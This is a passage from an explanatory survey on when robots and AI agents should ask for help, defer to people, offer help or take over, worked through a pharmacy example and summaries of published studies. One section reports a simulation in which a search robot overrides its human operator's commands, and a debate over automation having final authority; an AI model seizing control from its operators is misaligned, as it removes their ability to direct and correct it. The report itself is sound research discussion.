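The robot could occasionally read a label alone, but it would lose about 4 points per attempt compared with asking. It could instead make supervised attempts, in which it and Ana both read the label and the pharmacy uses her reading. If comparing the two readings takes another point's worth of Ana's time, 20 supervised attempts would lose 20 points, compared with about 81 for 20 attempts alone.

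Suppose the robot's true rate is 0.85 and it gets 17 of the 20 right. Its estimate rises to 0.75 and it starts reading alone, which earns about 4 points more per label than asking. After about five labels, it has made up the 20 points it lost on the supervised attempts. If its true rate is 0.6, it has lost 20 points only to confirm what it already believed. Supervised attempts are therefore most useful when many labels remain, or when something has changed, such as the camera.

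The robot also needs correct answers to check its attempts against. If it uses Ana's readings, it will count a correct reading as wrong whenever she makes a mistake. A robot that is right 85% of the time would agree with her on only about 70% of labels (0.85 × 0.82), assuming they never make the same mistake, so its score would never reach 0.72. Checking a sample with the doctors who wrote the labels would avoid this.

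### Learning whom to trust with each case

A system can also learn from past cases when to ask for help. Early versions of this idea, called rejection learning, let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The model hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong, even if the person is worse at them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with the person's own error on each case. The two methods are equivalent only if the person is equally reliable on every case. For example, a model may be bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

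Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, to minimize errors, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the asking rule without a penalty for asking, which they note is easy to add.

They also showed how to train a network to follow the rule. The network has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring. Training raises the output for the correct answer, and the output for deferring too if the expert got that case right. Suppose the network's best answer has a 0.58 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.82 chance. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at 0.58/1.82 = 0.32 for that answer and 0.82/1.82 = 0.45 for deferring, so the network defers.

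Training both decisions together also lets a small network focus on cases the expert finds hard. With a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, the combined system classified 70% of images correctly, compared with 62% for a system that estimated the model's and the expert's reliability separately.

The advantage was smaller when the expert's answers came from real people, who classified 95.2% of the images correctly on their own. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy by deferring on 48% of images, while the system with separate estimates reached 95.1% by deferring on 21%. The extra 1.2 points of accuracy required about 28 more requests per 100 images. Those requests are worthwhile only if the penalty for each is less than about 4% of the difference in value between a success and an error, and in the pharmacy it is 10%. Training included no such penalty, so it did nothing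 to limit requests.

Deferring can also make a system less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap for a simulated expert was only 3 points. When the system with separate estimates divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap grew to 45 points.

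Mozannar and Sontag's main training data contained the correct answer and the expert's answer for every case, so they could score the model even on cases it would later defer to the expert. A robot learning on the job usually sees the result only for whoever did the task, so if it always hands a task to its partner, it doesn't learn whether it could do the task itself.

Later work extends the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers training a predictor from scratch and adding deferral to an existing one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) assigns each expert a consultation penalty, and the best system picks the expert with the lowest expected total loss, including this penalty. In the pharmacy, asking a senior pharmacist who reads 90% of labels correctly would be worth 1 point after subtracting 6 for the interruption,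 so the robot should still ask Ana.

### Asking which action the person meant

A robot may have to ask because an instruction is unclear. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it has to work out which one they mean. The person already knows which bowl they meant, so their chance of success is close to 1. With the pharmacy's points, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

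Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for such cases. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
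2. The model chooses a letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from 400 example scenarios where the right option is known. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the cut-off so that the right option passes in at least 341 of them. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter version so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples it has. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask for help if the plastic bowl scored 0.5 and the metal one 0.3. If they scored 0.8 and 0.1, it would pick up the plastic bowl.

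The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. The system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for a better model.

#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee applies only to new scenarios from the same source as the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee on a hospital ward. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot can meet it and still fail on most ambiguous instructions. For example, if 80% of instructions were clear, a robot that got all of those right and a quarter of the ambiguous ones right would meet an 85% target.

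KnowNo also assumes that people choose correctly, that the scene description is accurate, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen trials, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it chose an acceptable plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks. Asking made a large difference, but the guarantee covered only the choice of action, so the robot could still choose correctly and fail to carry out the action.

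The system also doesn't account for the burden of interrupting someone. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had a robot sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. To meet a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method asked in every trial, but even at 92%, a busy person might prefer to sort the food themselves.

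### Do language-model agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that language-model agents could otherwise at least partly complete. They then ran the agents to see whether the missing details mattered. This gave 285 incomplete tasks, some of which agents could still solve by guessing. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details.

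The table shows how often the agents asked for help on two sets of tasks. It also shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts when the agents could ask.

| Model | Using software tools: asked | Gain | Repairing code: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 12% | 4 |
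| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0% | −1 |

These gains don't account for the burden of frequent questions. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 gained as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but less than half as much per question. On the code repairs, though, Sonnet seems to have asked too little. It solved 79% of the incomplete tasks whether or not it could ask, while GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could.

Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive an interruption would be by telling Sonnet different things about the user. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs and gained 25.6 points in partial progress. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points.

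Sonnet therefore asks fewer questions when asking is more of a burden, and its extra questions bring diminishing returns. The first 62 questions beyond the executive's 124 added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. We can't tell whether Sonnet stopped at the right point, because the researchers described the burden in words and never gave it a numerical value.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues tested models on incomplete tasks from a simulated software company and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on tasks from the same source. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, and by then a wrong guess could already have wasted much of it.

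#### Unclear goals and unstated rules

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. They altered 48 tasks so that the goal, context or constraints of each were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's tools and the information it sees. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

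Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers assumed that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

| Unclear part of the task | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
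| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped agents much more when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. If a request names a file but not the result wanted, an agent may notice that it doesn't know what to produce. But if the request is for "a suitable summary", the agent can write something and think it has finished. Pu and colleagues similarly observe that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions.

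With missing constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but no run succeeded, because every finished run broke a rule that the instructions had left out, such as a ban on using certain data. The score of zero partly reflects the design of the test, since an agent can't follow a rule it doesn't know. But agents also seldom checked for missing rules. Because no run succeeded, the estimated gain of 3.2 points must come entirely from runs in which the agent asked, which suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of runs.

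The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over all the unclear conditions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, while agents using the same models in the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

Under the asking rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this, using 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining software systems. The agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Cues about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected their behaviour.

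### Asking a person who may refuse

An agent with complete instructions may still lack the skill to follow them. Yang and colleagues trained models to delegate problems they couldn't solve, but those models never had to persuade anyone to take the work.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a robot system called MICoBot that divides household jobs with a person by talking to them. In one job, the robot can fetch a package and a pair of scissors but can't cut the package open. For each step, MICoBot compares two costs:

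- *Robot:* its expected time, including time lost to failed attempts.
- *Person:* 10 × their expected time ÷ the probability that they will agree to help.

The factor of 10 means a minute of the person's time counts as much as ten minutes of the robot's. Suppose a step would take the robot 300 seconds and the person 20. If the person has a 0.8 chance of agreeing, the cost of asking is 250, so the robot asks. If the chance is 0.5, the cost is 400 and the robot tries the step itself. MICoBot assumes that people who agree always succeed, so its partner model includes willingness but not competence.

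The robot's expected times come from about 100 simulated attempts at each action. A language model estimates the person's willingness from the conversation so far. In one session, this estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. Counting only acceptances and refusals, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, would have given 0.25 and then 0.5.

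The recovery suggests that the person refused partly because they thought the robot could do the job. In another exchange, a participant told the robot to open the package itself, then agreed to open it once the robot explained that it couldn't. A refusal can therefore come from a false belief about the robot, like those that Lee and colleagues' robot tried to correct, so a robot shouldn't treat every refusal as unwillingness.

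#### What the trials showed

Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a language model that divided the work without estimates of the robot's capabilities. MICoBot's teams completed the whole job in 78% of trials, compared with 28% for the language model (p = 0.007). MICoBot made 2.9 requests for help per trial, and the language model made 0.9. In the gift-wrapping job, the language model repeatedly assigned the robot to put on the lid or cut the tape, neither of which the robot could do.

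Yu and colleagues calculated that the language model would have succeeded only 33% of the time even if the robot had perfectly performed every action it was designed for and people had always agreed to help. The language model's main problem was therefore how it divided the work. MICoBot's success required more work from people, who did 40% of the steps instead of 18%.

The trials give little evidence that estimating the person's willingness was useful. In 80 simulated trials, MICoBot succeeded 63.75% of the time with the estimate and 62.5% without it, a difference of one trial. A robot that couldn't start a conversation, and so couldn't ask for help, succeeded 5% of the time. The simulated job was opening the package, so the robot needed help with the scissors even if the person seemed unwilling.

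Yu and colleagues also compared 33 of the willingness estimates with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, and found an average error of 0.11. A simple count would have matched that share exactly, so the check doesn't show whether the language model predicts the next answer better than counting would.

### Choosing which person to ask

When several people could help, the agent also has to choose whom to ask. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents ARFA, a method for a robot that collects medicines from shelves. When the robot gets stuck, it can ask an operator in the room or one who controls it remotely.

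ARFA keeps a lower and an upper bound on each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and adjusts them after each result. A problem also has a requirement in each of these areas. An operator scores 1 in an area if the requirement is below their lower bound, 0 if it is above their upper bound, and something in between otherwise. ARFA averages the three scores and computes

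capability score × (reward − share of the repair time so far)

The reward is higher for urgent problems and for operators who have been quick in the past. The last term spreads the work between operators. Suppose a problem has an urgency of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The local operator takes 30 seconds on average and has done 60% of the work, while the remote operator takes 65 seconds and has done 40%. The expression in brackets is then 0.16 for the local operator and 0.20 for the remote one. If both are fully capable, the remote operator gets the job despite being slower. If the remote operator's capability score is only 0.7, the local operator gets it.

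When urgency is low, the value in brackets can be negative. A smaller capability score then brings the total closer to zero, so ARFA favours the less capable operator. With urgency at 0.1 and the work shared equally, the totals would be −0.35 for the local operator and −0.26 for the remote one. This flaw may do little harm, because less urgent problems also have longer time limits.

Genua and colleagues tested ARFA with ten pairs of people who solved Sudoku puzzles while they waited for the robot to need help. For the first 20 minutes, the robot sent problems to each person in turn, so that ARFA could learn what each of them could do before the robot started choosing whom to ask.

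| | Random choice | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Remote operator's success rate | 40.5% | 55% |
| Total time spent on problems | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Difference between the operators' repair times | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |

People solved Sudoku puzzles equally fast under both methods. Random choice is a weak baseline because it sometimes sent the remote operator objects that only someone in the room could move. A fixed rule that gave those objects to the local operator would have avoided these errors without estimating anyone's capabilities, but the study didn't test one. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from learning what each person could do.

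## When should the agent offer help or take over?

Ana is counting loose tablets while the robot stands idle. The robot has counted tablets 18 times without an error, so its estimate for itself is 0.95. Ana has counted five batches correctly and three incorrectly, which gives Beta(6,4) and an estimate of 0.60. The robot can respond in three ways:

- *Give information.* It lights up a tray whose weight doesn't match her count, and she carries on counting.
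- *Offer to do the task.* It asks whether she would like it to count, and she decides.
- *Take over.* It starts counting without waiting for an answer.

A correct count earns 10 points and an error loses 20, so Ana's counting is worth −2 points on average and the robot's is worth 8.5. If she hands the tablets over, the pharmacy gains 10.5 points. An offer interrupts her whether or not she accepts, which loses 3 points, so its average value is

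10.5 × (chance that she accepts) − 3

This is positive if the chance exceeds 3/10.5, or about 0.29. In general, with these points, the robot should offer when

chance of acceptance × (robot's probability − person's probability) > 0.10

If Ana accepted every offer, this would be the asking rule with the roles reversed. If she accepts half of them, the robot's probability of success must exceed hers by more than 0.20, so it should offer only if hers is below 0.75.

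Information is useful only if it improves her count. If the light raised her chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70, it would be worth 3 points. The light would be worthwhile if she could take it in at a glance, but if a spoken warning interrupted her, the interruption would cancel the gain.

Taking over is worth 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 points whether or not Ana wants the help. An offer is worth less unless she is certain to accept, so by this calculation the robot should always take over. This is partly because the calculation treats her refusals as random. But Ana might refuse because this batch contains half-tablets, which the robot has never counted. In that case, taking over would lose points, and asking first would avoid the loss.

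### What the sum leaves out

The 3 points cover a single interruption but not annoyance, which may build up over a shift until Ana ignores the robot. Some of this annoyance should eventually appear as a lower chance that she accepts help. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students and found that those who expected unrequested help to be annoying were less willing to accept it, and those who expected it to adapt to them were more willing.

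The sum also leaves out lost practice. If Ana counts so rarely that her chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the pharmacy loses an average of 1.5 points on each batch she later counts without the robot. Helping may be a mistake even if Ana accepts, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, help that people prefer in the moment can lead to worse results later if they rely on it too much. Ana may also want to do the work herself. The robot could subtract points for each of these drawbacks, but it would have to learn from her how many.

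### Taking over from a struggling operator

Rescue workers often steer robots through disaster sites from a distance, under stress and short of time. *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) tested whether such a robot should sometimes override its operator. In the simulation, a robot searched an area of about 60 by 60 metres for ten victims. At each moment, it observed how much of its surroundings it had searched, whether it had found a victim, and whether the operator was searching the same area or moving to a new one. It then either followed the operator's command or drove towards the largest unexplored area.

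The operators were also simulated. The novice steered in random directions, the expert knew where the victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of them half the time. Over thirty runs, letting the robot take over significantly improved the search with the novice (p = 0.0025) and the intermediate operator (p = 0.027). It made no significant difference with the expert (p = 0.565), whom the robot rarely overrode.

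Random steering is easy to improve on, and a simulated operator can't resent losing control or struggle with the robot to get it back. Jiang and Odom left the question of trust to later work. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could identify useful moments to take over, but it doesn't show that a team with a real operator would do better.

The robot responded only to the current state of the search and kept no record of the operator's competence, so a novice would keep control as soon as they improved.

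Jiang and Odom also recount a disagreement about who should have the final say. Billings argued that only the human operator should decide when automation changes what it is doing, while Moray and colleagues argued that the automation needs final authority when there is no time to consult anyone. In the pharmacy there is time to consult Ana, so the agent has little reason to take over the tablets from her.

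### Speaking up when plans diverge

A team of skilled people can still fail if each member believes someone else is doing a task. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, traces such problems to mistaken or mismatched beliefs about the plan, which can arise when team members can't see what the others are doing.

Zhang and colleagues at MIT built an assistant to catch these mismatches. According to MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, it watches what team members do and infers what each one is planning and what each believes about the others' plans. If the plans are incompatible, it sends a message to correct a belief, tell someone what to do, or ask a question. In a search for disaster victims, for example, it might tell one rescuer that a colleague has already gone into a room, or point out that nobody is covering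 part of the building.

The researchers tested the assistant in a simulation where a robot had to match a container to a person's drink. When the robot misunderstood which drink the person had chosen, the assistant consistently intervened with the right information. MIT AeroAstro gives no figures for how much this improved the results. The assistant selects from a list of possible beliefs that its designers supply, so it can't recognise a misunderstanding they didn't think of.

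In the pharmacy, Ana might think the robot is counting a batch while the robot expects her to do it, so nobody counts the batch and it earns nothing. A message that prompts the robot to count it gains 8.5 points, or 5.5 after subtracting 3 for the interruption. Estimates of who counts better would not have revealed the problem.

In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl modelled teammates' beliefs from the chat messages of 145 people in 29 teams. They report that their agent could generate interventions that would make a team perform better than people alone. But the teams they studied contained only people, so this result is a prediction.

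### How people respond to help they didn't request

The rule for offering help depends on how likely the partner is to accept, which varies with timing. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while a system measured their mouse movements and skin conductance. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, the system offered an explanation written by a language model.

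Each person answered three blocks of 20 questions, in random order. As the person worked, the system adjusted how readily it offered help. In one block it offered help more readily when the person seemed to need it more, in another it did the opposite, and in the third it made the adjustments at random.

| | Well timed | Random | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers per block | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
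| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Offers accepted per block | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

People accepted nearly four more explanations in the well-timed block than in the badly timed block, and got about two more answers out of 20 correct. Their accuracy may have improved because they got more help, rather than because each explanation came at a better moment.

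The study can't show how much the offers helped compared with no offers. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 21 percentage points over a calibration block, in which people averaged 41%. But everyone did that block first, and all three later blocks included offers, so practice may account for some of the gain.

People accepted even the badly timed offers at a rate above the pharmacy's threshold of 0.29, so by the pharmacy's calculation those offers would be worth making. But people reported more effort in the block with badly timed offers, and they rated the system's goodwill towards them about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 when the offers were well timed.

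An earlier experiment with programmers also found that people can benefit from an assistant they would rather not use. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that waited for questions, and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions. All three versions raised the share of software tests that the students' code passed, by 12% to 18%. Between 80% and 90% of the students who used the two less insistent versions preferred them to the ordinary assistant. Only 47% of those who used the most insistent version, which waited as little as five seconds between suggestions, preferred it, although it raised the pass rate by about 12%. But the ordinary assistant couldn't see the students' code, so some of the benefit may have come from the other versions' access to the code and not from their unrequested suggestions.

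#### Waiting for a break in the work

Developers seem most receptive to offers of help when they have just finished something. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days. An assistant offered to suggest improvements 229 times, at three points in their work. Developers opened 52% of the offers made after they had saved finished work to the project's history, and 46% of those made after they had given the AI an unclear request. When they had just rejected an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% and actively dismissed 62%.

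People can open an offer without using the suggestion. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Even so, 66% said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, though the study had no control group to check this against. In another study, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), people opened 42% of 1,100 unrequested suggestions, even though they had chosen in advance what kinds of help they wanted and when.

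Players of a game in *Oops, Not Now* (2026) also complained about timing, but rarely about the advice itself. Four of the ten disliked the assistant's interruptions, and one said it commented on every change before he had finished making changes.

The pharmacy robot could wait until Ana finishes a batch and then recount it. If the extra time is worth 1 point and the pharmacy uses the robot's count, recounting gains 9.5 points. An offer she is certain to accept gains only 7.5, because it interrupts her. Recounting also lets her keep practising, though she might dislike having a robot check her work.

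#### Does it help to ask first?

Designers might expect people to find an offer of help less intrusive than help that arrives unasked, because an offer leaves the decision to them. Harari and Amir (2025) tested this in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* with 571 working adults, who imagined preparing a presentation. In one version of the story, they asked an AI for help. In another, the AI offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed. In the third, the AI had already produced a draft. Participants rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence and how willing they would be to accept it.

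| | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked for help | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| AI offered help | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| AI provided help unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Both kinds of unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, and asking permission first made no significant difference. The effect was small, since the three versions explained only about 2% of the variation in threat. The comparison may have hidden some benefit of asking, because the offer required people to upload their data while the draft was ready to use. People who imagine a pop-up message may also react differently from people who get one every day.

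Harari and Amir's first experiment, with 761 people, compared help from an AI with help from a human colleague. People found unrequested help about equally threatening from either. They found requested help more threatening from the AI (2.37) than from the colleague (1.83), so waiting for Ana to ask wouldn't entirely remove the threat.

People may welcome useful information more than a question. The 20 people who tried the assistant in *ProAgent* (2025) preferred specific facts, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help. But unrequested ideas can feel intrusive. One writer in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) felt that they invaded their "territory", but welcomed suggestions about phrasing. Participants' sense of owning their text didn't decline overall, perhaps because requested and unrequested suggestions appeared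 side by side and people often couldn't tell them apart.

### Ratings that sustain themselves

A more serious objection is that offering help can stop the robot from updating its rating of Ana. The robot offers to count because it rates her at 0.60. If she always accepts, it gets no new evidence about her counting, just as it gets none about her label reading if it never asks her to read labels. In that case, it would stop offering only when its estimate for her reached 0.85. That would take 17 correct counts in a row, and she can't make any while the robot does all the counting.

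An estimate that is too low can also become accurate because the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot puts Ana's chance of success at 0.60 when it is really 0.80. The robot's offers lead her to stop practising, and her real chance falls to 0.60. If the manager then tests her, the robot's estimate will look perfectly calibrated. The test compares the estimate with her present ability, so it can't show that the robot's offers caused the decline.

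Help can also make an agent rate its partner too highly. *Assisting agent's effect on the trustworthiness of their human teammate* (Delia, 2022) compared 20 people who worked with an ordinary software agent in a simulated rescue with 20 whose agent also offered extra help. The helpful agent's partners scored higher on its measurements of ability and benevolence, but they didn't rate themselves significantly higher. One component of the ability score was the share of all victims the team had rescued, including those the agent carried to safety. An agent that uses such a score credits its partner for work the agent did, so it should record assisted and unassisted results separately.

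Errors in ratings may also fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose two new technicians both count correctly 90% of the time. The robot has no results for either, so it starts from their shifts' past results, which give Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90, for the day shift and Beta(6,4), with a mean of 0.60, for the night shift, where the lighting used to be poor. If the robot expects people to accept half its offers, it makes no offers to the day technician but immediately offers to take over the night technician's work. She would need six correct counts in a row to stop the offers, and she has a 53% chance of getting her first six right. If the night shift employs more older people or more immigrants, those groups lose more of the work, even though the robot records neither age nor origin.

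Switching off unrequested help could have uneven effects as well. In *Need Help?*, women tended to benefit more from the suggestions than men did.

Kuo and colleagues followed developers for five working days, and the students in *Need Help?* programmed for only 40 minutes. Studies this short can't show whether ratings sustain themselves in real teams, and the arithmetic shows only how that could happen, not how often it does.

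### Letting people see and correct the estimate

The robot could answer the objection by showing Ana her rating and the results behind it. She might recognise that two of her three errors came from a batch of crumbling tablets that nobody could have counted. If the robot removes those two errors, her record becomes Beta(6,2), with a mean of 0.75. Assuming she accepts half the robot's offers, that mean is high enough for it to stop making them.

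Ana could also abuse this power by deleting real errors to avoid interruptions, or by lowering her rating to get rid of dull work. The robot could instead let her note the conditions of each count, such as "crumbling tablets", but not change the result. It would then file the two errors under a different kind of task. Seeing 0.60 on a screen may also threaten her sense of competence more than the offer of help does.

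The robot could also let old results lapse, but this helps only if it gathers new evidence too. Discounting the old results alone moves its estimate of her accuracy back towards the starting value of 0.5. Halving the weight of her eight results gives Beta(3.5,2.5), or 0.58, which would make the robot slightly more likely to take over her work. To gather new evidence, it could leave her next ten batches to her and recount each one afterwards. If she gets nine right, the estimate becomes 0.83 with the old results discarded and 0.75 with them kept.

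None of this deals with work that Ana wants to do herself regardless of her rating. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative an assistant takes on each task. Participants in *Need Help?* asked for similar controls, such as a switch to turn the suggestions off. With a setting like this, Ana could tell the robot to count tablets only when she asks, and it would not need to estimate how much she enjoys counting.

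### The EU's rules on allocating tasks

In the European Union, an employer who uses such a rating will have legal duties. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest general requirements on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that normally qualify. Point 4(b) covers systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about the terms of working relationships, promotion or dismissal.

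A robot that takes counting away from Ana because of her record appears to fall under this point. It is less clear whether a robot "allocates" a task by making an offer she can refuse, but even if it doesn't, keeping scores of her work may count as evaluating her performance. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's performance at work.

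The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. If the system continues to learn while in use, the supplier must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs, as can happen with self-sustaining ratings. The employer must inform workers and their representatives before using the system, and assign a competent person to oversee it.

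Article 86 also gives a worker a right to an explanation when her employer uses the system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the employer for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She probably wouldn't have this right if the robot took over one batch of tablets, but she might if she lost a promotion because it had taken over her work. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to change the estimate. Data protection law separately gives people rights to see their personal data and correct inaccuracies.

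The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Article 86 also concerns only high-risk systems, but it is in a separate chapter of the Act, so its starting date is less clear.

Several kinds of assistant seem to fall outside point 4(b). A robot that asks for help because its own success rate is low doesn't judge anyone's behaviour or traits, and neither does one that gives each batch to whoever is free. An assistant that comments on a developer's code, as Kuo and colleagues' did, is also outside if it neither assigns work nor evaluates the developer. A version designed to help managers rate developers from the same data would come under the rules. People who use an assistant privately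 don't have an employer's duties under the Act.

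## How can the agent explain its choice by who can do what?

When the pharmacy robot brings Ana a handwritten label, she may want to know why it didn't read the label itself. The robot chose by comparing its chance of success with hers, so it can build an explanation from that comparison, in three layers:

- *Evidence:* the robot has read 6 of 10 handwritten labels correctly, and Ana has read 8 of 9.
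- *Comparison:* asking her was worth about 1.5 points, reading the label alone about −2.5, and leaving it unread 0.
- *Condition:* if the robot had put its own chance of success above about 0.72, it would have read the label alone.

The evidence justifies the choice by showing that the two estimates were reasonable. The comparison explains the choice, provided the robot really made that comparison. The condition also explains the choice, because the choice depended on it.

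The programmer's rule that sends every handwritten label to a person after six in the evening shows why the condition matters. At seven o'clock, the evidence is still true and asking Ana is still worth more than reading alone. But the condition is false, because the robot would have handed this label over even if it read 99% of labels correctly. Someone could check this by raising the robot's estimate of its own accuracy and seeing whether its choice changes.

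The robot also has to decide which condition to include in its explanation. It would need six correct readings in a row to raise its estimate for itself above 0.72. But if Ana misread one more label, its estimate for her would fall from 0.82 to 0.75, asking her would be worth −0.5 points, and the robot would leave the label unread. An explanation that mentions only the robot's side wouldn't show how close the choice was. But telling Ana that the robot will stop asking her after one more mistake might sound like a threat. The robot could instead say that it has only nine results for her, so its estimate may soon change.

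Giving counts also means the robot doesn't have to explain how it calculated its estimate. Its estimate for Ana is 0.82, but 8 out of 9 is 0.89, and she may wonder why they differ. The difference comes from the Beta(1,1) starting point, and few pharmacists will want that explained. "Eight of nine" also shows how little evidence there is.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed an early model of what an agent should show its partners. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and each of the model's three levels supports one of these.

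| Level | What the agent shows | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | The robot has a handwritten label and is bringing it to Ana |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Asking her is worth more than reading alone |
| 3 | Its predictions, their chance of success and their uncertainty | She has a 0.82 chance of reading it correctly, judging by nine results |

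The comparison belongs to level 2, and the evidence supports the forecast at level 3. The model has no separate place for the condition. A later version, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), makes transparency two-way and adds information about the team, such as each member's abilities and responsibilities.

The 2018 paper reviews an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that gives a reason to include level 3. People judged an agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and some of the plans were wrong. According to the National Academies committee, adding the agent's reasons raised correct acceptance of its plans by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding level 3, the agent's predictions and uncertainty, then raised correct acceptance by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so it mainly helped people catch the agent's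 mistakes.

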